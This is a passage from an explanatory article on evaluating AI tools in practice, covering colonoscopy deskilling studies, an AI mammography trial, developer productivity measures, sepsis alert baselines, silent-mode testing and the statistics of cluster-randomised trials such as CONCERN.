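The most serious objection is that doctors might have searched less carefully after the AI arrived because they had more patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the system. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent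 inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were rushing.

The table above would look the same if the extra work had lowered detection by 6 points in every procedure and the AI had restored 3 of those points. In that case, the AI would have been helping, with no loss of skill. Results from similar Polish centres without AI could have helped separate the two explanations, since those centres would have gone through the same suspension.

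The patients also changed. Those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

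The results also depend heavily on a few doctors and centres. The study's figures imply the following rates for colonoscopies without AI:

| Centre | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, as regression to the mean would produce. Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A three-month baseline is too short to show whether 39.7% was normal for that centre or reflected an unusually good autumn. Several years of monthly results, as used in an interrupted time series, would have made this much clearer.

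Even if the decline in skill was real, its effect on patients is uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

### Have other studies found the same thing?

In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

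| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, and neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. This is the best evidence so far against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a loss of skill might disappear once doctors go back to working without AI.

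The Norwegian result also does not rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. For inexperienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last periods, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 procedures there over three years and found that detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) disputes that this is reassuring, because doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI than in the rooms with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract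 doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, so the difference could also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. The hospital did not randomise patients, and matching them on recorded characteristics can't rule this out.

A much larger American study avoids the problem of doctors working in both groups. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a comparison of over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly selected to have AI and 97 that served as controls. AI increased detection among doctors at every skill level. Working with AI at one facility is unlikely to affect the skills of doctors at another, so this result makes it harder to argue that the benefits in earlier trials came only from a weakened comparison group.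 The study doesn't show how well the doctors with AI would do if the AI broke down.

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in that study. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argues that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job when AI takes one over. It recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with it switched off. This would detect later declines, but a hospital would still need results from before the AI arrived to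 know whether its doctors had already got worse.

### The Swedish trial

Sweden tested a newer kind of AI for mammography in a randomised trial before using it widely. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for about 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022. In one group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

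| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not increase false alarms, unlike the older software that Fenton's team studied. The trial was randomised, so this comparison did not depend on earlier records.

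Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, a difference of only 11 cancers, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Ecancer presents this as a benefit of AI, but showing a 12% reduction reliably would take well over half a million women in each group. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, and AI passed that test. That result is still useful because an interim analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

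The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening also partly reflects how that share is calculated. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because the extra cancers count towards both the number found and the total, the share would have risen to 78.4% even if the number appearing between screenings had stayed at 93. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, in which case the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Results from the next screening rounds should help distinguish the two, since earlier detection now would leave fewer cancers to find later.

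The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Its comparison can't rule out a loss of skill like the one suspected in Poland. If radiologists who worked with AI also read mammograms for the group without it, any decline in their unaided performance would lower that group's 73.8% and make the AI look better. The same radiologists' detection rates from before the trial began in April 2021 could show whether that happened.

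## What has to be recorded before a system is switched on?

An organisation needs a written plan of what its baseline will measure, for whom and for how long. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina made such a plan for Sepsis Watch, a sepsis predictor it developed itself and switched on in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the preparations. They included most of what a baseline needs, but the records the hospital used did not cover the winter.

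The plan should begin with the decision that the data will inform, such as whether to keep a system, change it or extend it to other sites. Duke intended to extend Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals if the pilot succeeded, and it did so in June 2019. However, the analysis of patient outcomes was still under way when Sendak and colleagues wrote their paper. Duke may have had other good reasons to expand, but a hospital that wants patient deaths to influence its decision has to say in advance which results would justify expansion and which would lead it to switch the system off.

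The next step is to choose one primary outcome, the main result by which the system will be judged. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should justify any secondary outcomes by their relation to the primary one. Duke's primary outcome was a process measure, the share of sepsis patients who received a recommended set of tests and treatments on time. Deaths were a secondary outcome. An improvement in the primary outcome would not show that more patients survived.

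### Why activity is a poor primary outcome

Two 2026 studies of software developers show how much the choice of outcome matters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

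| Measure | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that had recorded only lines of code would think its developers had become 17 times as productive. If it had recorded releases, it would see that they had risen by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and launch the product.

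Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that downloads and user reviews had not risen to match. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where some of the benefit might be.

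The other study followed a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Its main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase, because output was also changing across the whole company. The exact size of AI's contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

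When a company turns a measure into a target, staff may raise the number without doing more useful work. A study by He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces.

The target didn't capture a change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company undid changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, but reviewers who look less closely may also notice fewer mistakes. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes. He and colleagues had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell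 whether these fixed old faults or new ones in code written by AI. It would have helped to log when each fault first appeared, starting before the rollout.

### When the system changes who gets counted

Deaths are a better outcome than activity, but a sepsis alert can also distort the death rate. Suppose it prompts staff to order more tests, and the tests identify 50 extra patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway:

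| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients labelled as having sepsis | 100 | 150 |
| Deaths among those patients | 20 | 20 |
| Death rate among those patients | 20% | 13.3% |
| Deaths from any cause among all admissions | 100 | 100 |

The death rate among sepsis patients has fallen by a third, but the alert has saved nobody. The error can also go the other way. If early treatment stopped 20 mild infections from becoming sepsis, the hospital would record 20 deaths among 80 cases instead of 100, and its death rate would rise from 20% to 25% even though its patients were better off.

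The Japanese figures for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, may show the first pattern too. In *Epidemiology and outcomes of septic shock in Japan*, the death rate among these patients fell by 29% between 2010 and 2020, but deaths from septic shock per 1,000 inpatients fell by only 14%.

The problem also makes it harder to interpret one of the more encouraging studies of a sepsis predictor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. The death rate among sepsis patients was 10.3% in the 705 days before the alert was switched on and 9.5% in the 145 days after. But the departments also recorded more sepsis, 7.9 cases a day, up from 7.2. These figures imply 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before the alert and 0.75 after.

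COMPOSER may still have worked. The later period ran from December to April, when a hospital might expect more infections. Patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, which is evidence against an influx of milder cases. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without the alert. However, a death rate for every patient who came to the two departments would have been more convincing, because it wouldn't depend on who was diagnosed with sepsis.

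A hospital can avoid this by counting deaths from any cause among all admissions, or among all arrivals if the alert might affect whom it admits. Counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen, also prevents the rate from falling just because dying patients go home or to a hospice sooner. But counting all deaths makes the alert's effect harder to see. In the table, sepsis accounts for a fifth of all deaths, so an alert that prevented 10% of sepsis deaths would reduce total deaths by only 2%. A hospital can report both rates, but it should be suspicious if only the rate among labelled patients improves.

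Process measures can have the same fault. If an alert leads staff to run tests sooner, patients meet the criteria for sepsis sooner, and the time from then to antibiotics may lengthen even if the drugs arrive no later. Measuring from the patient's arrival avoids this.

### Other measures, harms and subgroups

Process measures are still worth recording because they can explain why a system did or didn't work. At Duke, 90% of sepsis patients already had a blood culture within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics and 51% had everything on the hospital's three-hour list. An alert could therefore improve the antibiotic rate much more than the blood culture rate. For systems meant to save time, the College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British police forces, recommends tracking what staff do with the hours they save. That requires a record of how they spent their time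 before the system was introduced.

Some work leaves no useful record. A government department might know how many grant applications its staff assessed, but not how good their judgements were. Frontier Economics recommends changing existing monitoring before the rollout to capture what the evaluation will need, and prioritising the most important measures where collection is expensive. It also recommends describing existing practice precisely. At Duke, for instance, the nurses who would receive Sepsis Watch alerts had rarely dealt with emergency doctors before, so the system introduced a new working relationship as well as a prediction.

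The plan should list the expected harms, and the study should include the patients who might suffer them. A false alarm may lead to people without sepsis getting antibiotics they don't need, and a study that includes only sepsis patients will miss that harm. Duke planned to measure overtreatment, while Boussina and colleagues did not examine effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis. To find less obvious risks, Frontier Economics suggests a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and propose reasons why.

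The College of Policing also advises forces to identify which groups a system might affect differently and to design the evaluation to detect this. The subgroups need to be in the plan from the start, partly because each must have enough people to show a difference. Deaths fell significantly after the alert at one of the two San Diego hospitals but not at the other. Because the numbers at each site were smaller, this could reflect a real difference between the hospitals or just chance.

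### Definitions, access and dates

A hospital should write down which records count as a case, where they come from and which patients it will exclude. For example, English hospitals received new guidance on coding sepsis in April 2017. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* describes how some hospitals then reported higher sepsis mortality and others lower, in some cases at the same time as a programme to improve care. These changes could easily have been mistaken for the effect of an AI system installed that spring.

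The choice of codes matters even when the guidance stays the same. Klompas and Rhee (2016), in *Sepsis and the theory of relativity*, discuss Spanish data in which 55% of patients with an explicit code for severe sepsis died, compared with 29% of those identified only from separate codes for infection and organ failure. The share with an explicit code rose from 51% to 64% in five years. Klompas and Rhee suggest using clinical data instead, such as laboratory results and antibiotic orders. This reduces the effect of changes in coding, but an alert can still change which tests and drugs doctors order. The safest course is to keep the raw records from both periods so analysts can apply one definition to both.

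The plan also needs a log of who had access to the system, who used it and when. He and his colleagues could date each developer's first use of AI because the tools recorded usage every month. Without those logs, they would have had only the date of the order to double output, and the number of pull requests barely changed at that point. The logs also show that some developers were already using an AI tool in February 2025, so the early 2025 baseline included some AI use. The logs didn't record which model each developer used, so it was difficult to separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience.

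Changes to the system belong in the same log. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model's version for the length of a trial. When that isn't practical, the next best option is to record the date of each change. Two months after the launch, Duke released a new version of the Sepsis Watch interface and changed whom the nurses called, from the nurse in charge of intake to the one at the patient's bedside. If treatment had sped up in January 2019, evaluators would have needed a dated record of these changes to consider them as a cause.

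A baseline should normally cover at least a full year. Duke's published baseline runs from March to August 2018, but Sepsis Watch started in November. Using that baseline to judge Sepsis Watch's first months would compare winter patients with spring and summer ones. Several years are better, because they also show the long-term trend and how much the results usually vary.

The baseline should also end before people start preparing for the system. Frontier Economics warns that outcomes can change in anticipation of a rollout. In San Diego, preparations began about six months before the launch, during Boussina and colleagues' baseline period. If these preparations improved care before the launch, the comparison would have understated the project's total effect. Duke's baseline ended two months before the launch, so it excluded the final four weeks, when the team spent nearly a dozen hours a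 week building relationships between nurses and doctors.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, an organisation runs the system on live data but hides its output from the people who would act on it. Researchers also call this a silent trial or shadow mode.

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on old images from a Toronto children's hospital but 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing, and it classified every new patient's kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were not. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to about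 0.85, and a retrained model reached about 0.91 on a second group of patients. No patient was treated on the basis of the faulty predictions.

Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model for bias and found that it caught every case in girls that needed surgery, but the test data contained only six. Even if all six were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%. A longer silent period would have made this check more useful.

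Silent mode also shows how many alerts the system would have sent and how staff handled those patients without them. Duke ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months and used the results to set its alert threshold, aiming for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour for the one nurse who would receive them. Senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate help. This safeguard was clearly right, but it meant the silent period was not completely free of the system's influence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that similarly used a silent period to choose its software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

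A hospital can later compare patients who triggered a hidden alert before the launch with patients who triggered a visible one afterwards. The same rule selects both groups, so extra sepsis diagnoses don't change who is counted. Comparing flagged patients after the launch with sepsis patients before it would be a mistake, because most flagged patients may not have sepsis.

This comparison works only if the model and threshold stay the same. Analysts should also use each patient's first alert, because staff may respond to it by ordering tests that affect the patient's later scores. Even then, patients from last summer differ from patients from this winter. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping alerts hidden for some patients after the launch, as MetroHealth did for half of its patients and the SCREEN trial did on wards still waiting to receive them.

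Silent mode can't show whether the system helps. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports on a model that silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. This tested how accurate the predictions were, but not whether staff would have used them to get children home sooner.

### How many deaths are needed?

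For a rare outcome, the precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. If a hospital expects D deaths in a period, chance alone will typically move the count by about √D in either direction. Suppose it compares two periods of equal length and the system reduces deaths by a proportion r. The expected difference is rD, and its typical chance variation is √(D + (1 − r)D). To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times that variation, which gives:

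D ≈ 7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

Duke's baseline recorded 122 deaths among 1,377 sepsis cases in six months. At that rate, it would need the following:

| Reduction in deaths | Deaths needed in the baseline period | Length of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 7 months |
| 20% | 353 | 17 months |
| 10% | 1,490 | 6 years |
| 5% | 6,115 | 25 years |

The hospital would also need a period of the same length after the launch. A 10% reduction would be an excellent result for software, but Duke would take about 12 years to detect it, by which time the software, the treatments and the patients would have changed. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise these numbers by 70%.

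This helps explain why hospitals choose process measures. Duke would need about 1,560 sepsis cases in each period, or roughly seven months, to detect a rise from 51% to 56% in the share of patients who received everything on its three-hour list.

Hospitals can detect a change in deaths sooner by pooling their data. Six hospitals that each had as many sepsis deaths as Duke would together record about 1,490 a year. A hospital working alone should still count deaths, but as a check for serious harm, and its plan should state the smallest change in deaths it could detect. Otherwise, people may read a result that is not statistically significant as evidence that the system had no effect.

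### Publishing the plan

The organisation should publish its analysis plan before anyone sees results from the live system. Duke's baseline lists nine measures. If the nine were unrelated and each was tested at the 5% level, a system with no effect would have a 37% chance of showing a significant change on at least one. Duke's measures are related, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Analysts who can also choose the start date, the definition of sepsis and the patients to exclude have many more chances to find an apparent benefit, even if they try to be honest.

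Duke publicly registered its study, including the primary and secondary outcomes. The team had considered randomising but chose a before-and-after comparison, partly because a small group of trained nurses would have found it hard to treat some patients with the system's help and others without it. Sendak and colleagues proposed using the pilot's data to recruit more sites for a cluster-randomised trial, in which each site would work either with the system or without it.

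## Why randomise whole wards, schools or offices?

A cluster-randomised trial uses chance to decide which groups, such as wards, schools or offices, get an AI system and which carry on without it over the same period. Researchers usually prefer to randomise individuals because those trials need fewer people, but they randomise groups when the people in a trial would otherwise influence each other, which is common with AI tools.

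Suppose a hospital shows a sepsis alert for a random half of the patients on a ward. The same nurses look after all the patients, and after a month of alerts they may start checking everyone's breathing more often. In an office, someone with an AI assistant may write a template that colleagues without one copy. Pupils with an AI tutor can explain its answers to friends who don't have one. These are forms of contamination, which Budzyń and colleagues also suspected in colonoscopy trials.

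Contamination usually makes a system look less effective than it is. Say that 10% of patients die without the alert and 8% with it. If the nurses' new habits give 30% of the comparison patients the full benefit, 9.4% of that group will die, and the trial will find a reduction of 1.4 points instead of 2. If c is the share of the comparison group that gets the benefit:

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

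A smaller difference is also harder to detect, so the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − c)², which is about 2 in this example. Recruiting the extra patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would still understate the effect.

Randomising individuals can also make AI look better than it is. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers using AI produced many more changes for their colleagues to review. If the company had randomised individual developers, those without AI might have lost working time to the extra reviews, and their lower output would have exaggerated AI's benefit.

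Randomising individuals can still work when a system's value lies in information about one particular patient. MetroHealth hid its sepsis alerts for half its patients, so doctors couldn't act on them. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a similar plan for 200 patients on two London surgical wards, where everyone wears the same sensors but readings set off alerts for only half the patients. Staff can undermine such a design. In the CoMET trial, some hospital beds had a display of AI risk estimates, and clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds. In a review of 28 randomised trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) judged CoMET to be at high risk of bias for this reason.

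### The price of clustering

Patients on the same ward share nurses, equipment and often a type of illness, so their outcomes tend to be alike. Each extra patient from a ward therefore adds less information than a patient from a new ward. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters, such as wards, rather than within them. It ranges from 0, where patients on the same ward are no more alike than patients on different wards, to 1, where everyone on a ward has the same outcome.

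The design effect is the factor by which a clustered trial needs more people than one that randomises individuals. With m people in each cluster:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula follows from the variance of a ward's average. If the ward's m patients were independent, that variance would be σ²/m, where σ² is the variance for a single patient. But each patient shares some variation with the m − 1 others on the ward, which multiplies σ²/m by the design effect.

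With 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 2.99, so 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. If 10% of patients die on average, even this small ICC means that wards' underlying death rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so rates of 7% in one ward and 13% in another would both be quite ordinary.

Adding wards helps much more than adding patients to the same wards:

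| Trial (ICC of 0.01) | Patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wards of 200 | 10,000 | 2.99 | 3,344 |
| 50 wards of 400 | 20,000 | 4.99 | 4,008 |
| 100 wards of 100 | 10,000 | 1.99 | 5,025 |
| 100 wards of 200 | 20,000 | 2.99 | 6,689 |

Doubling the number of wards doubles the information, while doubling the number of patients on each ward adds only 20%. A ward can never provide more information than 1/ICC independent patients, or 100 here, however many patients it treats.

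Clustering can therefore reduce a trial's chance of detecting an effect more than the contamination it prevents. A design effect of 2.99 reduces that chance as much as contamination of 42% of the comparison group. A researcher who expects less contamination than that could randomise individuals and need fewer patients, but would underestimate the effect. That may be acceptable in a trial of whether a tool has any effect, but it is a poor way to find out whether the tool is worth its price.

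Smaller clusters reduce the number of extra participants that a cluster-randomised trial needs. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 66 emergency doctors in San Diego. A large language model checked whether each patient's care had met a US standard for treating sepsis, and doctors in one group got feedback on the results. With fewer than five patients per doctor, even an ICC of 0.05 would give a design effect of only about 1.2. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, while deaths did not differ significantly.

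But doctors in the same department talk to each other, so contamination was more likely than between hospitals. The doctors also knew their group before they saw the patients, which could have affected which patients entered the study. The feedback group had 180 patients and the other group 121. The biggest improvement was in a fluid requirement that depends heavily on documentation, so some of the gain may have been better paperwork.

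### When there are only a few clusters

Randomisation makes groups similar on average, but with few clusters they can easily differ by chance. Kyriacos, Jelsma and colleagues (2015), in *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, tested a paper chart with warning scores, plus training for nurses, on six surgical wards in Cape Town. They randomised wards because nurses might apply what they had learned to all their patients, even unintentionally. By chance, two-thirds of the sampled patients on the wards given the chart had had orthopaedic surgery, compared with a third on the other wards. Women made up 37% of one group and 63% of the other.

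Six wards can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. If researchers compare ward averages and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found, the p-value cannot be below 0.10. Kyriacos and colleagues instead analysed 114 patient records, 19 from each ward, and had no estimate of the ICC. If it had been 0.05, those records would have given as much information as 60 independent ones.

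Earlier records help with both problems. Researchers can pair wards that had similar death rates in the past and toss a coin within each pair, so chance can't put all the worst wards in one group. They can also adjust the final results for each ward's earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between wards that makes clustered trials need more wards.

In the trial with 50 wards of 200 patients, suppose each ward's underlying death rate would have stayed the same without the alert. Adjusting for the outcomes of 200 earlier patients per ward would make the trial as precise as one with about 6,100 independent patients, instead of 3,300. With 1,000 earlier patients per ward, that number would rise to about 8,500, recovering most of the precision lost to clustering. Real wards change over time, so the actual gain would be smaller.

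### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is an early-warning score based on how nurses keep records. Nurses often notice small changes, such as paler skin or slight confusion, before a patient's vital signs get clearly worse. They then tend to check the patient more often and write more notes. A machine-learning model uses these patterns to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The score updates every hour and appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see.

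Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the score on 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). Half the units got the score and half carried on as usual, for a year in each health system between October 2020 and October 2022. Clinicians move around the hospital, so randomising individual patients or clinicians would have risked mixing the groups, according to the trial's protocol (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, 2021).

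| | With the score | Usual care | Adjusted difference in risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 36% lower (22% to 47% lower) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower (1% to 14% lower) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 25% higher (9% to 43% higher) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 16% lower (34% lower to 8% higher) |

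NEJM Journal Watch puts the reduction in deaths at one per 250 patients. The trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders, which partly explains why so few died in either group. Rossetti and colleagues originally reported that the score shortened hospital stays by 11.2%. A correction in 2026 reduced this to about 4%, according to Yin and colleagues.

There are reasons to be cautious about a 36% reduction in deaths, which is remarkably large for a coloured icon. The trial randomly assigned 9 intensive care units to the score and 12 to usual care, and patients in the usual-care group had slightly more long-term illnesses. Adjusting for these and other differences hardly changed the result for deaths, but it shrank the apparent reduction in sepsis from 18% to 7.5%. The protocol included a plan to collect six months of records from before the launch, but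 the trial's main models didn't adjust for each unit's earlier death rate. They adjusted for patients' characteristics, the health system and time in intensive care. If the units with the score were already safer in ways those variables don't capture, the estimate would overstate the benefit.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. There were about 820 stays per unit, so even a tiny ICC would have a large effect. Rossetti and colleagues state that they accounted for clustering, yet the intervals in the table are almost exactly as wide as they would be if every stay were independent. Perhaps the units really did differ very little after adjustment. If they didn't, the results vary in how much clustering they could withstand:

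| Result | Largest design effect at which it stays significant | Corresponding ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 5.4 | 0.005 |
| More transfers | 2.8 | 0.002 |
| Less sepsis | 1.2 | 0.0002 |

The fall in deaths is fairly robust, but the fall in sepsis could easily be due to chance. The corrected interval for length of stay is more than twice as wide as the original, as one would expect if the first analysis didn't fully account for clustering.

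### How transfers can rise while deaths fall

An unplanned transfer to intensive care can mean that a patient got worse, or that staff noticed the danger and acted in time. Nurses may record a concern without anybody responding to it, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* points out. If the score makes that concern visible to the whole team, doctors may move the patient sooner, when treatment is more likely to work, and transfers would then go up because care had improved.

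The trial counted only each patient's first event, so a patient who went to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer and not as a death. More transfers could therefore lower the number of recorded deaths even if just as many patients died.

That can't be the whole explanation. For every 10,000 stays, units with the score had about 18 more transfers and 40 fewer deaths. Even if all 18 of those extra patients had died in intensive care, 22 of the 40 deaths would remain unexplained. The 18 extra transfers also can't have saved 40 lives by themselves. The rest of the reduction would have to come from moving other patients earlier, better care on the wards, differences between the units or chance. Counting every death in hospital, including those after a transfer, would make the result much easier to trust.

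Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises two later analyses by the trial's researchers. In the first, which covered 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from units with the score were less likely to die. This is encouraging, but transferring milder cases would lower the death rate without saving anybody, just as diagnosing milder sepsis does. In the second, which covered 54 patients with sepsis, those who moved sooner after their score rose were more likely to survive. The timing of the moves wasn't randomised, so the patients who moved early may have differed in other ways.

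Other hospitals have seen both patterns. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a 2015 study in which one ward had more transfers and fewer deaths after it introduced automated alerts, while a second ward saw no change. It also covers a 2013 randomised trial in which alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts identified at-risk patients well, but neither transfers nor deaths differed between the groups.

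### What randomised trials of sepsis alerts have found

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled every randomised trial of sepsis alerts for adults found in a search up to June 2024. There were only seven, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner and left hospital about a quarter of a day earlier, but both differences could be due to chance.

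The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends that hospitals screen for sepsis. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues argue that the trials don't support this and that guideline writers should reconsider it. They are right that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that alerts fail. The estimate is close to the 19% reduction that Kim, Ko and colleagues found in mostly non-randomised studies, but the randomised trials are too small to distinguish a reduction of that size from no reduction.

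The design effect helps explain why larger trials are rare. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. A cluster trial with 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01 would need about 81,000, spread over roughly 400 wards. The much larger SCREEN trial, which came too late for this analysis, used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert.

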